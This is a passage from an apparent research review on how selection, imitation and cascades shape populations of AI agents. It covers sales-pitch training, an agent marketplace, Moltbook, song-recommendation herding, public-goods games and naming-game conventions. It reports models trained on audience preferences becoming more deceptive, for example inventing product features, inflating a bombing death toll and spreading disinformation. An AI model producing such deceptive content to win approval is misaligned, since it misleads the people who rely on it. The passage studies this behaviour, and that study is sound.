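After each set of games, every user compared results with a randomly chosen peer and could copy that peer's model and instruction. Users were more likely to copy a peer the more that peer's payoff exceeded their own. In the larger groups, the population moved towards selfish instructions, and total payoffs fell to a low level.

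### Training on an audience's choices

Developers can also apply selection to a single model's outputs by training the model on the ones an audience prefers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. Then 20 simulated people, each played by GPT-4o mini with its own personality, commented on both and picked one. The model trained on the version most of them preferred. In the variant shown below, it also learned to predict their comments.

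The gain in the table is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. The harm rates are the percentages of messages that another model, GPT-4o, flagged before and after training.

| Setting and type of harm | Qwen: gain | Qwen: harm rate | Llama: gain | Llama: harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.52 | 0.91, 1.27 | 5.93 | 2.28, 2.60 |
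| Elections: disinformation | 3.04 | 5.70, 7.23 | 4.87 | 5.08, 6.41 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 3.04 | 26.69, 29.87 | 4.87 | 23.02, 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.51 | 1.66, 4.79 | 2.43 | 7.78, 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 7.51 | 1.60, 1.86 | 2.43 | 0.98, 1.37 |

Harm rose in nine of the ten cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The exception was Llama on social media, which gained approval while its disinformation fell by more than a quarter.

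The abstract reports relative increases, which sound larger than the absolute ones. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's change from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more posts in every hundred. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those two figures come from different training methods, and its election figures come from different models.

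The approval seems real, since people in El and Zou's study preferred the trained Llama's product description to its rival in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The trained model's version therefore won about 1.3 times as often as it lost, a bigger advantage than the exaggerating seller had. Misrepresentation can't account for much of this advantage, because training added only about three misleading descriptions per thousand, so most of the improvement must have come from something else in the writing.

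It is less certain that the audience's preferences caused the extra harm. With the simpler training method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half, from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its win rate rose by less than a tenth of a point. Fine-tuning a model on its own writing may make it less accurate whichever version the audience picks. The study compared the trained models with untrained ones. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen versions would have shown how much of the change selection caused, as the neutral condition did in the arithmetic market.

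### What an accepted offer reveals

In a negotiation, a refusal shows the other side that an offer was too low, and an acceptance shows that it was enough, but not by how much. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is unusual in showing what the same people's agents would accept under different conditions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about belongings they wanted to sell and things they might buy. Agents then traded for them in the company's messaging system for a week, each with a $100 budget and without human approval of any deal. In the market that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

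Three other markets ran at the same time with the same employees and goods. In two of the four, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees didn't know which markets included Haiku agents.

The same broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. In the first market, Opus asked for $75 and turned down an offer of $55 before settling. The buyer's agent would evidently pay $65, so the seller could have received at least $27 more in the $38 sale. The seller could not have learned this from that sale, because the buyer's acceptance looked like success.

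Across the 161 items that sold in at least two markets, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The instructions people gave their agents mattered less than the model. Sellers who asked for tough bargaining got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from their higher asking prices, and buyers who asked for it didn't pay significantly less.

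People with the weaker agent did not notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. They also ranked their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result. If the choices had been random, a split at least that uneven would have occurred about a third of the time.

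An owner who doesn't notice a bad agent has no reason to replace it, so users' choices put little pressure on agents to bargain well. Selection by money works even if nobody notices, because an agent that loses a few dollars on every deal will eventually run out of money, as in the arithmetic market. Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and strangers with more at stake might check their agents' deals more closely.

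### Upvotes on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It works much like Reddit. Agents post and comment in topic-based communities and vote on each other's contributions, while people can officially only watch. An upvote is a form of acceptance that takes little effort (the next section covers what readers can infer from a high score). Two studies of whether agents adjusted to their scores reached opposite conclusions.

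| | Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* | Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet* |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do an agent's next posts resemble its high-scoring posts more and its low-scoring posts less? | After its highest-scoring post, does an agent post more, and do its posts move away from its stated persona? |
| Sample | Agents with at least two full blocks of posts (for example, ten posts each) | About 45,000 agents for the first part, 9,214 for the second |
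| Comparison | The same posts with their scores shuffled | The same agent before and after its highest-scoring post |
| Result | No difference from the shuffled scores | Popular agents posted more afterwards, and 71% of agents moved away from their persona |

The results don't strictly contradict each other. An agent could post more often after a success without changing what it writes about, or could drift away from its persona without moving towards the kind of content that had earned it votes. Only the first study tested whether upvotes select among kinds of content, and it found that they don't.

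Its test is also better controlled, because shuffling the scores removes only the link between a post and its votes and keeps everything else about an agent's history, much like the neutral condition in the market experiment. The test could still miss a weak effect, since over half of all posts on Moltbook received no upvotes and the "best" and "worst" posts in a block often had nearly the same score.

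Feng and colleagues measured the share of each agent's posts that came after its highest-scoring one. The share averaged about 60% for the most popular agents and about 35% for those in the middle of the ranking. However, an agent that posts at a steady rate will score above 50% whenever its best post comes early, even if it isn't responding to anything.

The drift in content has a similar problem. Average similarity between posts and persona fell from 0.345 before the best post to 0.256 after it, but agents' posts and comments were moving away from their personas anyway. In a separate analysis of agents active for at least a week, average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. In addition, 57% of all posts in the dataset were machine-readable messages from a token-trading scheme, most of them posted on a single day, February 9. An agent that joined the scheme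 after its best post would seem to have abandoned its persona because of the upvotes. Repeating the comparison around a randomly chosen post from each agent would show how much of the drift was related to success.

### Why the votes had little effect

Agents may have had little to learn from the votes. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days. The length of a post had almost no correlation with its upvotes (0.063), and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. Downvotes on posts came to 0.6% of upvotes, whereas on Reddit they are typically 10% to 20% of all votes. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that upvotes grew with the size of a discussion to the power 0.78, so a discussion ten times as large had about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit.

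When agents objected to something, they did so in words. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the token-trading messages in communities devoted to other subjects, and 305 of them were complaints.

The platform's instructions explain much of this. Moltbook agents typically fetch a checklist from the site regularly and carry it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instructions to trace how agents' behaviour followed changes in them. Limits on how often an agent could post took effect at once, but advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist. They also report that the agents had no memory between sessions, although Li, Li and Zhou list memory among the platform's features. Without such memory, an agent can't model new posts on its earlier ones that did well.

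### Who was posting

Some of the posts originated with people rather than the agents. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that security researchers found an unsecured database showing about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and that the site's design let people post directly as any agent. Li estimated how common human involvement was from the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, and a person who prompts it by hand disrupts that pattern. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. An agent whose gaps average four hours, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25.

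Of 7,807 agents with at least three posts, 26.5% scored below 0.5, which the study treats as a sign of autonomy, and 36.8% scored above 1, which it treats as a sign of human influence. The rest were unclear. None of six phenomena that made Moltbook famous, such as agents founding a religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three began with irregular accounts, one with an account of mixed pattern, and two with accounts that had posted too little to classify. A 44-hour shutdown provided a further check because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular.

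Irregular timing doesn't always indicate a person. Among the 100 most active long-lasting agents in the larger dataset, Zerhoudi and colleagues found 99 with irregular timing, most of which posted or commented in rapid bursts separated by long pauses. One had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, faster than any person could type. These agents look like scripts working through batches, so the 36.8% probably includes some automated accounts. But a script, like a human prompt, is not evidence that an agent is acting on its own judgement.

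Human involvement complicates the dispute over whether agents respond to upvotes. An owner who sees that a post has done well may prompt the agent to write more. The agent's output would then rise after a success, as Feng and colleagues describe for the most popular accounts, but the owner would be the one responding to the upvotes. Neither study of adaptation separated accounts by the timing of their posts. Repeating both tests on only the accounts that post at regular intervals would show whether the agents themselves respond to approval.

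## Learning from other agents' choices

A high score is stronger evidence of a post's quality when the voters judged the post for themselves. If fifty agents each read a post and upvote it, their votes are fifty pieces of evidence. If only two agents read it and forty-eight more upvote it because it already has votes, the score is the same, but the evidence comes from only two agents.

The same is true of other visible choices, such as the neighbour's decision to carry an umbrella. Copying often takes less effort than finding out independently. But if enough agents copy, later choices stop adding new evidence. Economists call the result an information cascade, in which agents follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence.

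### A queue of buyers

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that cascades can arise even among agents that reason perfectly. Suppose several companies' buying agents decide, one after another, whether to buy from a new supplier, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each agent runs a private test that is right 70% of the time. It also sees whether each earlier agent bought, but not that agent's test result. It buys if, given this evidence, the supplier is more likely to be good than bad, and tosses a coin if the two are equally likely.

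The first agent follows its test, so the second can work out the result. If the first agent bought, the second buys when its own test is favourable and tosses a coin when it is unfavourable, because the two results then cancel out.

Now suppose that the first two agents both bought and the third agent's test is unfavourable. With a good supplier, the first two would both buy with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595. With a bad one, the probability is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195. Bayes' rule combines this with the third agent's own result:

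P(good | two purchases, unfavourable test) = (0.595 × 0.3) / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) = 0.567

The third agent should therefore buy despite its unfavourable test. It would also have bought after a favourable one, so the fourth agent learns nothing from the third one's purchase and faces the same decision, as does every agent after it. An onlooker should put the chance that the supplier is good at 70% after the first purchase, at 75.3% after the second, and still at 75.3% after the hundredth.

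The same reasoning applies to refusals. Whether the supplier is good or bad, the first two agents both choose correctly 59.5% of the time and both choose wrongly 19.5% of the time. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, and their choices cancel out, leaving the third agent in the same position as the first. The chance that the group ends in a wrong cascade is therefore 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7%. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten agents is about 0.04%.

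An agent that ignored the others and followed its own test would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching the others helps only a little. If the agents could see each other's test results and followed the majority, they would be wrong 2.6% of the time with 21 results and about 0.001% of the time with 101. Most of this information never reaches the other agents, because an agent in a cascade makes the same choice whatever its test shows.

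### Small changes to the queue

Better information for one agent can make the group worse off. Suppose everyone knows that the first agent's test is right 71% of the time, while the others' tests are still right 70% of the time. If the second agent's result conflicts with the first's, it no longer tosses a coin but copies the first agent, whose test is more reliable. Everyone else copies too, so the group is right 71% of the time, down from 75.3% when all the tests were right 70% of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the most respected opinions from influencing the rest.

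Agents can make a wrong cascade less likely by giving slightly more weight to their own evidence. If they broke ties by following their own test instead of tossing a coin, the first two choices would reveal two test results, and the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 24.7% to 15.5%.

Later agents can also keep learning from earlier ones if choices are more detailed. In the example above, the third agent puts the chance that the supplier is good at 56.7% after an unfavourable test and at 87.7% after a favourable one. The fourth agent cannot tell which result the third saw from a plain choice between buying and not buying, but it could if the third announced its estimate or based the size of its order on that estimate.

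Cascades are also fragile, because even a long run of purchases can rest on very little evidence. Suppose that after a hundred purchases someone publishes one more test result, also 70% reliable, and it is unfavourable. An onlooker should now put the chance that the supplier is good at 56.7%. If the next agent's own test is also unfavourable, it puts the chance at 35.9% and refuses to buy.

### How people's cascades correct themselves

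People often give earlier choices less weight than they should according to the model, and this can protect the group. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) states that a bad choice can persist only if later people choose it at least as often as earlier people did.

Suppose only 15% of people would prefer option A to option B if they chose alone, but by chance 95% of the first group picked A. If the next group's choices fall halfway between their own preferences and what they see, 55% of them pick A. With two groups of equal size, A's overall share is now 75%. The group after that picks A only 45% of the time, and the share keeps falling towards 15%. Any such averaging eventually brings the share back towards people's own preferences. For A to stay ahead, people would have to pick the majority option more often than they saw others pick it, for example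 97% of the time after seeing 95%.

Van de Rijt reanalysed six experiments in which an inferior option had a head start, and found that the better option gained ground in each. In one of them, people guessed which of two urns a ball had come from after hearing earlier guesses. Mistakes stopped spreading because people paid too little attention to those guesses. In a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, the better option eventually won every time.

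In another of the six, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), 14,341 people could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw no information about other people's choices. The rest were divided among eight worlds, and each saw only the download counts from their own world. Popularity was more unequal in these worlds than in the group without counts, and different songs became hits in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but otherwise success was hard to predict. In a follow-up with 12,207 people, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts reversed the true popularity counts. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the best songs eventually recovered.

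### The song experiment with language models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the music study with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have seen them in training, and presented each only as a title and lyrics. They gave each agent an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. The agent saw all 48 titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one.

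For each model, Hashemi and colleagues created 17 worlds:

| Condition | Worlds | Agents in each | What each agent saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with recommendation counts |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Titles ordered by recommendation count, with the counts |

Each world started with no recommendations, and the program updated the counts after every agent. Across the 13 models, 168,480 agents took part.

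The researchers used two main measures. Divergence shows how far a world's recommendations moved from those in the independent world. If song i received a share p(i) of the recommendations in an influence world and q(i) in the independent world, divergence is the sum of

p(i) log [p(i) / q(i)]

over all the songs. Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two influence worlds. A market with two songs shows why both measures are needed. Suppose each song gets half of the independent recommendations. If the first song gets 80% in every influence world, divergence is 0.19 and unpredictability is zero, because the agents always exaggerate the same favourite. If the first song gets 80% in some worlds and 20% in others, divergence is still 0.19, but the outcome now depends on which song got ahead early.

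Seeing the counts increased both measures for every model. Average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Under strong influence, unpredictability averaged 0.0239 across the models, which means that about 57% of the recommendations in one typical world would have had to go to different songs for it to match another. For two random halves of the independent world, the figure was 7%.

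The first few agents had a lasting effect. The table compares predicting a song's popularity from its share in the independent world with predicting it from its share among the first 30 agents in the same influence world. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect prediction.

| Population | Weak: independent share | Weak: first 30 | Strong: independent share | Strong: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
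| People | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| Reasoning models (average of 5) | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Other models (average of 8) | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

Google's small model Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case. Under strong influence, its first 30 agents almost completely determined the songs' ranking, which depended little on how much the songs appealed to agents choosing alone.

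Hashemi and colleagues looked for self-correction by splitting each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and comparing both with the independent ranking. Among people, the later half was closer in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. Among the models, some worlds moved closer and others moved away, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The models might still have corrected themselves over a longer sequence.

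### The advantage of reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, stayed closer to their independent choices. The other models diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence, and were nearly twice as unpredictable. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people. Reasoning did not make the models ignore popularity, which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned in every reasoning record, and it did not make self-correction reliable.

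Reasoning itself may not explain the difference, because the reasoning models were also more capable, averaging 32.0 on a general index of ability compared with 11.4 for the others. Divergence fell as this score rose (correlation −0.85 under strong influence). The exceptions suggest that ability matters too. GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model, scored 19, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 24 without reasoning, and GPT-5 nano's strong-influence worlds matched its independent world less closely than Haiku's matched its own. Running the same model with and without reasoning would help separate the two explanations.

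More capable models may not resist cascades in other settings. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) describes a pipeline in which agents assess applications in turn and read each other's explanations. Agents based on models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. The paper attributes this to the larger models' more authoritative writing. However, copies of one model may agree about the same application without copying each other, so the agreement rate alone does not show how much of this was a cascade. (A later section covers how agents respond to stated answers.)

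### Why the comparison with people is rough

People in the original music study listened to and downloaded songs, and chose how many to try. The models instead read lyrics and had to recommend exactly four songs. When Hashemi and colleagues let the models pick 12, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, so the limit of four explains part of the effect. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output less random, did not reduce the effect.

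Even when the list was in random order, people tended to choose songs near the top, but most of the models did not. Some of the herding among people under strong influence may therefore have come from the position of popular songs rather than their counts. If so, the results understate how much more the models responded to popularity itself than people did.

The figures for the first 30 participants are also hard to compare. Under weak influence, 30 people listened to only about 114 songs between them and downloaded some of those, so the early counts were small and noisy. This probably explains part of the low correlation of 0.316.

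The task also had no correct answer, and nothing rewarded the agents for choosing well. A person who recommends a popular song may reasonably think that others will like it too. The models' collective choices depended heavily on early chance events, but this does not show that the resulting recommendations were bad. Each world contained only one model, and a mixture of models might behave differently.

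### How many contacts an agent can see

Agents on a social network see only what their own contacts do, whereas every agent in the song experiment saw the same totals. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) studied networks of 1,000 agents running the small open model Mistral 7B. Each agent learned how many of its contacts had shared a political post and decided whether to share it too.

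The agent's decision depended on more than the proportion of contacts who had shared a post. When 2 out of 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 out of 100 had, the rate was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. This increase would be odd if every contact had seen the post and judged it independently, because 80 refusals against 20 shares is stronger evidence against the post than 8 against 2. But some contacts may not have seen it, and the agents' instructions were to maximise engagement, not to judge whether the post was true or worthwhile.

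A post's content mattered most when few of an agent's contacts had shared it. If one of three contacts had shared a post saying that everybody should have the right to own a gun, the agent shared it 82% of the time. For the other three posts, the rate was at most 23%. On a sparse network, where most agents had few contacts, the gun post could therefore spread from 1.6% of agents to about 73%, while the other posts showed no such jump.

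Baumann and Starnini measured these rates by asking a single agent the same question 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of shares. They could then predict how far a post would spread through a whole network, including roughly how many initial sharers it needed to spread widely. When they ignored the number of contacts, the predictions were often wrong. The method works well here partly because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and these two counts.

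### Choosing who sees whom

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) examines what an operator should let agents see when their actions also affect each other's payoffs. Ten identical agents, all running the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B, played six games of 20 rounds each. By default, an agent saw only its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result. The experimenters could add up to 90 links, each letting one agent see another's past actions but not its payoffs. The study covered 1,080 episodes, with 12 runs in each condition.

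Ilami and Heydari describe imitation with a simple equation:

**a**(t+1) = ηθ\***1** + [(1 − η − κ)I + κM] **a**(t)

Here **a**(t) lists all ten agents' actions in round t. The game's feedback pulls the agents towards the target θ\* with strength η, and **1** is a list of ones that applies the same target to every agent. M records who observes whom, so M**a**(t) gives the average action each agent sees among its peers, and κ is how strongly the agent imitates that average. The identity matrix I leaves each agent's own last action unchanged, and 1 − η − κ is the weight on that action.

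For example, suppose an agent gave 10 tokens to a shared pool in the last round, the peers it observes gave an average of 4, and the feedback pulls it towards 20. If η is 0.1 and κ is 0.3, the agent lowers its next contribution to 0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 9.2 tokens. If it observed nobody, κ would be zero and it would instead raise its contribution to 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 tokens.

The equation is a deliberate simplification, and the researchers did not estimate η and κ. They tested for imitation by checking whether agents' actions were more closely related to those of the peers they could see than to those of the peers they couldn't. This was true in all six games. In five, agents moved towards what their observed peers had done. In the sixth, where crowding is harmful, they moved away from it.

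The table shows the group's total payoff, with later rounds discounted, when there were no links and when every agent could see every other. The last column gives the correlation between payoff and the number of links across all runs.

| Game | Each agent's choice | No links | All 90 links | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Take a safe reward, or pay to try an unknown option | 1,823 | 2,031 | +0.89 |
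| Sum guessing | Pick a number so that the group's total hits a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 | +0.35 |
| Stag hunt | Hunt hare alone, or stag, which requires all ten agents | 2,082 | 2,408 | +0.06 |
| Public goods | Keep tokens, or give them to a pool that benefits everyone | 9,299 | 5,514 | −0.60 |
| Threshold public goods | Keep tokens, or give them to a project that pays only after reaching 800 | 3,628 | 2,793 | −0.24 |
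| El Farol bar | Stay at home, or go to a bar that is pleasant only when uncrowded | 192 | 125 | −0.54 |

In the first three games, what attracts an individual agent broadly agrees with what helps the group, and seeing more of the other agents tended to help or make no clear difference. In the last three, seeing more reduced payoffs. The harm was clearest in the public goods game, where each token given costs its owner half a token but adds four to the group's total. The payoffs imply that agents gave an average of about 13 of their 20 tokens with no links and about 6 with all 90 links. They mostly copied each other's low contributions.

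The decline was uneven in the threshold game, where payoffs fell to 3,057 with 40 links, recovered to 3,572 with 70 and dropped to their lowest point with 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that seeing others' contributions both spread free-riding and helped the group coordinate on reaching the threshold.

### When copying the crowd defeats itself

The El Farol game is a congestion game, in which an option, like the driver's back street described earlier, becomes less valuable as more agents choose it. It is named after a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant until too many people come. If everyone expects the bar to be quiet because it was quiet last week, they will all go and it will be crowded, so a prediction turns out false when everyone shares it and acts on it.

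In Ilami and Heydari's version, an agent earns 1 point for staying at home. An agent that goes out earns 10 points if at most six of the ten agents go, and loses 2 if seven or more do. The group does best if exactly six go every night, which would give it a discounted total of about 821 points. If all ten stayed at home every night, the total would be 128. The agents actually got 192 with no links between them and 125 with all 90 links, which is slightly less than if they had never gone out.

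Game theory offers one explanation for that low figure. If each agent goes with a probability of about 71%, going and staying home both earn an average of 1 point. This is a Nash equilibrium, and the group again gets 128. To do better, agents have to take different actions, which is difficult when they are identical and react to the same information. If all ten see a crowd and stay home, all ten then see an empty bar and may go out together. With fewer links, agents have different views of the group, so such swings are less likely.

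Communication between agents doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar that became uncomfortable when 12 or more were inside. The agents could message others nearby. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the limit. Agents inside the bar did respond to crowding, choosing to stay put 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded. However, the prompt did not tell them to avoid crowds or to maximise anything, and many of their messages expressed enthusiasm for each other's company.

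### The layout of the links

Ilami and Heydari also fixed the number of links at 40 and varied their layout. The layout made little difference in the first three games. In the other three, the worst layout was a "barbell", two tightly connected groups joined by a narrow bridge. Its payoffs were 13% to 33% lower than those of the best layout, in which a few agents had many more links than the rest.

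This is surprising because clusters often protect cooperation in evolutionary models, where cooperators in a cluster help each other, earn more and spread. But that protection depends on agents copying whoever is most successful, as in the replicator rule. Here the links showed actions but not payoffs, so agents could copy only what was common. Within each half of the barbell, low contributions probably reinforced each other with little influence from outside. The four layouts differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show which feature of the barbell caused the harm.

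All these results come from one small model. Another model might copy generous contributions more readily than selfish ones, so seeing more could help it in the public goods game. The best Claude and GPT-4o runs in the donor game moved in opposite directions, which gives some reason to expect such differences. With only three games on each side, the overall pattern barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only one game covers congestion. An operator using a different model would need to find out which behaviour its agents copy before deciding how much to show them.

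## How populations settle on conventions

An agent can have good reason to copy others even when they have no information that it lacks. A driver in a new country keeps to the same side of the road as everyone else, and would do so even if the country had chosen that side by tossing a coin. Driving on a particular side is a convention, a behaviour that people follow because others do, even though an alternative would work equally well.

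The standard account comes from the philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969). One of his examples is a phone call that cuts off. Both people want to reconnect, which happens only if one calls while the other waits, and neither cares who calls. Each decides whether to call or wait based on what they expect the other to do. If the original caller usually calls back, both have a reason to stick to that pattern, although they never agreed on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that philosophers wanted an account without explicit agreement partly because of language, since people could hardly have met to agree on what their first words meant.

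In the two-player coordination game described earlier, both players choosing A is one such pattern, and both choosing B is another. It is harder to see how hundreds of agents that meet only in pairs could all settle on the same pattern.

### The naming game

Researchers study this with the naming game. It grew out of a 1995 model by Luc Steels of how a group might develop a shared vocabulary, according to *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007). Most experiments with language models follow these steps:

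1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each chooses a name from a list without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the names match, both gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent adds the two choices and the result to its memory, which holds only its last few interactions.

Suppose four agents choose between the names Q and M. Each picks the name its past partners have used most often. It breaks ties in favour of the name it saw most recently, and picks at random if it has no record yet.

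| Interaction | Agents | Choices | Points each | Their next choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | Q, M | −50 | M, Q |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | M, M | +100 | M, M |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | M, M | +100 | M, M |
| 4 | 2 and 4 | Q, M | −50 | M, Q |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | M, M | +100 | M, M |
| 6 | 1 and 4 | M, Q | −50 | M, M |

After six interactions, every agent has seen M more often than Q. All four now choose M, and each new match reinforces that choice. M won by chance. If agents 3 and 4 had both started with Q, the same six interactions would have ended with everyone choosing Q.

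The agents need to remember more than one interaction. If they remembered only the last one, mismatched pairs would keep swapping names, as in the coordination game, and the number of agents using each name would never change.

### Why agreement spreads

Each agent in this example tries only to match its next partner, not to bring the group together. Its best choice is therefore the most common name, as in the two-player game. Agents choosing at random from ten names average −35 points per interaction, compared with 100 once everyone uses the same name.

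Agents can't see which name is most common, but a majority grows when each agent chooses the name it met most often in a small sample. If 60% of agents use M, then M is the majority among five random partners 68% of the time. Once every agent's memory holds five new interactions, about 68% of agents will choose M. The next two refills bring the share to 81% and then 95%. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, which introduced the simplest version of the game, reports the same pattern of a long build-up before one name suddenly takes over.

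### Language models in the naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran the game in groups of 24 agents, with ten letters as names and a memory of five interactions for each agent. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. They prompted each agent to maximise its own points and described a game with a single partner, so nothing in the prompt revealed the wider group.

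Groups of every model agreed, and all but those running Llama 2, the oldest model, did so by round 15. (In the team's later work, a round contains as many interactions as there are agents, so each agent plays twice on average.) With Llama 3, groups of 200 also agreed, in a similar number of rounds, and so did groups choosing among all 26 letters.

Some letters became the convention more often than others, although all were equally useful. To find out why, the researchers reduced the list to Q and M. They measured how often an agent with no memory picked M, then ran 40 groups of each model. They also tested how many committed agents, which always use the same name, are needed to overturn an established convention.

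| Model | First choice is M | Groups settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50%, yet every Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 group settled on the letter M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias. Claude's 26 to 14 split is weak evidence of such a bias, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

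### Where the bias comes from

Individual agents are a source of the bias, but testing them with an empty memory can't reveal it. Llama 3.1 nearly always kept a name after a match (99.4% of the time) and switched after a mismatch (97.3%). Neither habit gives either name an advantage. A preference for M appeared after two mismatches in a row. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose M 54.9% of the time. An agent with the opposite history would have chosen M 45.1% of the time if the model had no preference between the names, but it chose M 84.8% of the time.

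By the third interaction, agents were choosing M about 56% of the time overall. M then turned up in more matches, which gave more agents a reason to keep it. A version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning showed a similar bias, so instruction tuning can't be the only cause.

### Overturning a convention

The number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention is its critical mass. The simple rule from the four-agent example shows why there is a threshold. Suppose a large group uses Q, and some agents commit to M. If 10% are committed, an ordinary agent rarely meets three of them in five interactions, and use of M levels off at about 11%. If 20% are committed, so many ordinary agents switch to M that they persuade others, and M takes over. The threshold for this rule is about 17%.

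The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67% across the language models, compared with about 25% in laboratory experiments with people. Conventions that groups tended to reach by themselves were usually harder to overturn. Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q abandoned it without any committed agents. The figures are rough, because they come from ten runs per condition, or three for Llama 3, and most of the groups had only 24 agents.

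### How group size decides the winner

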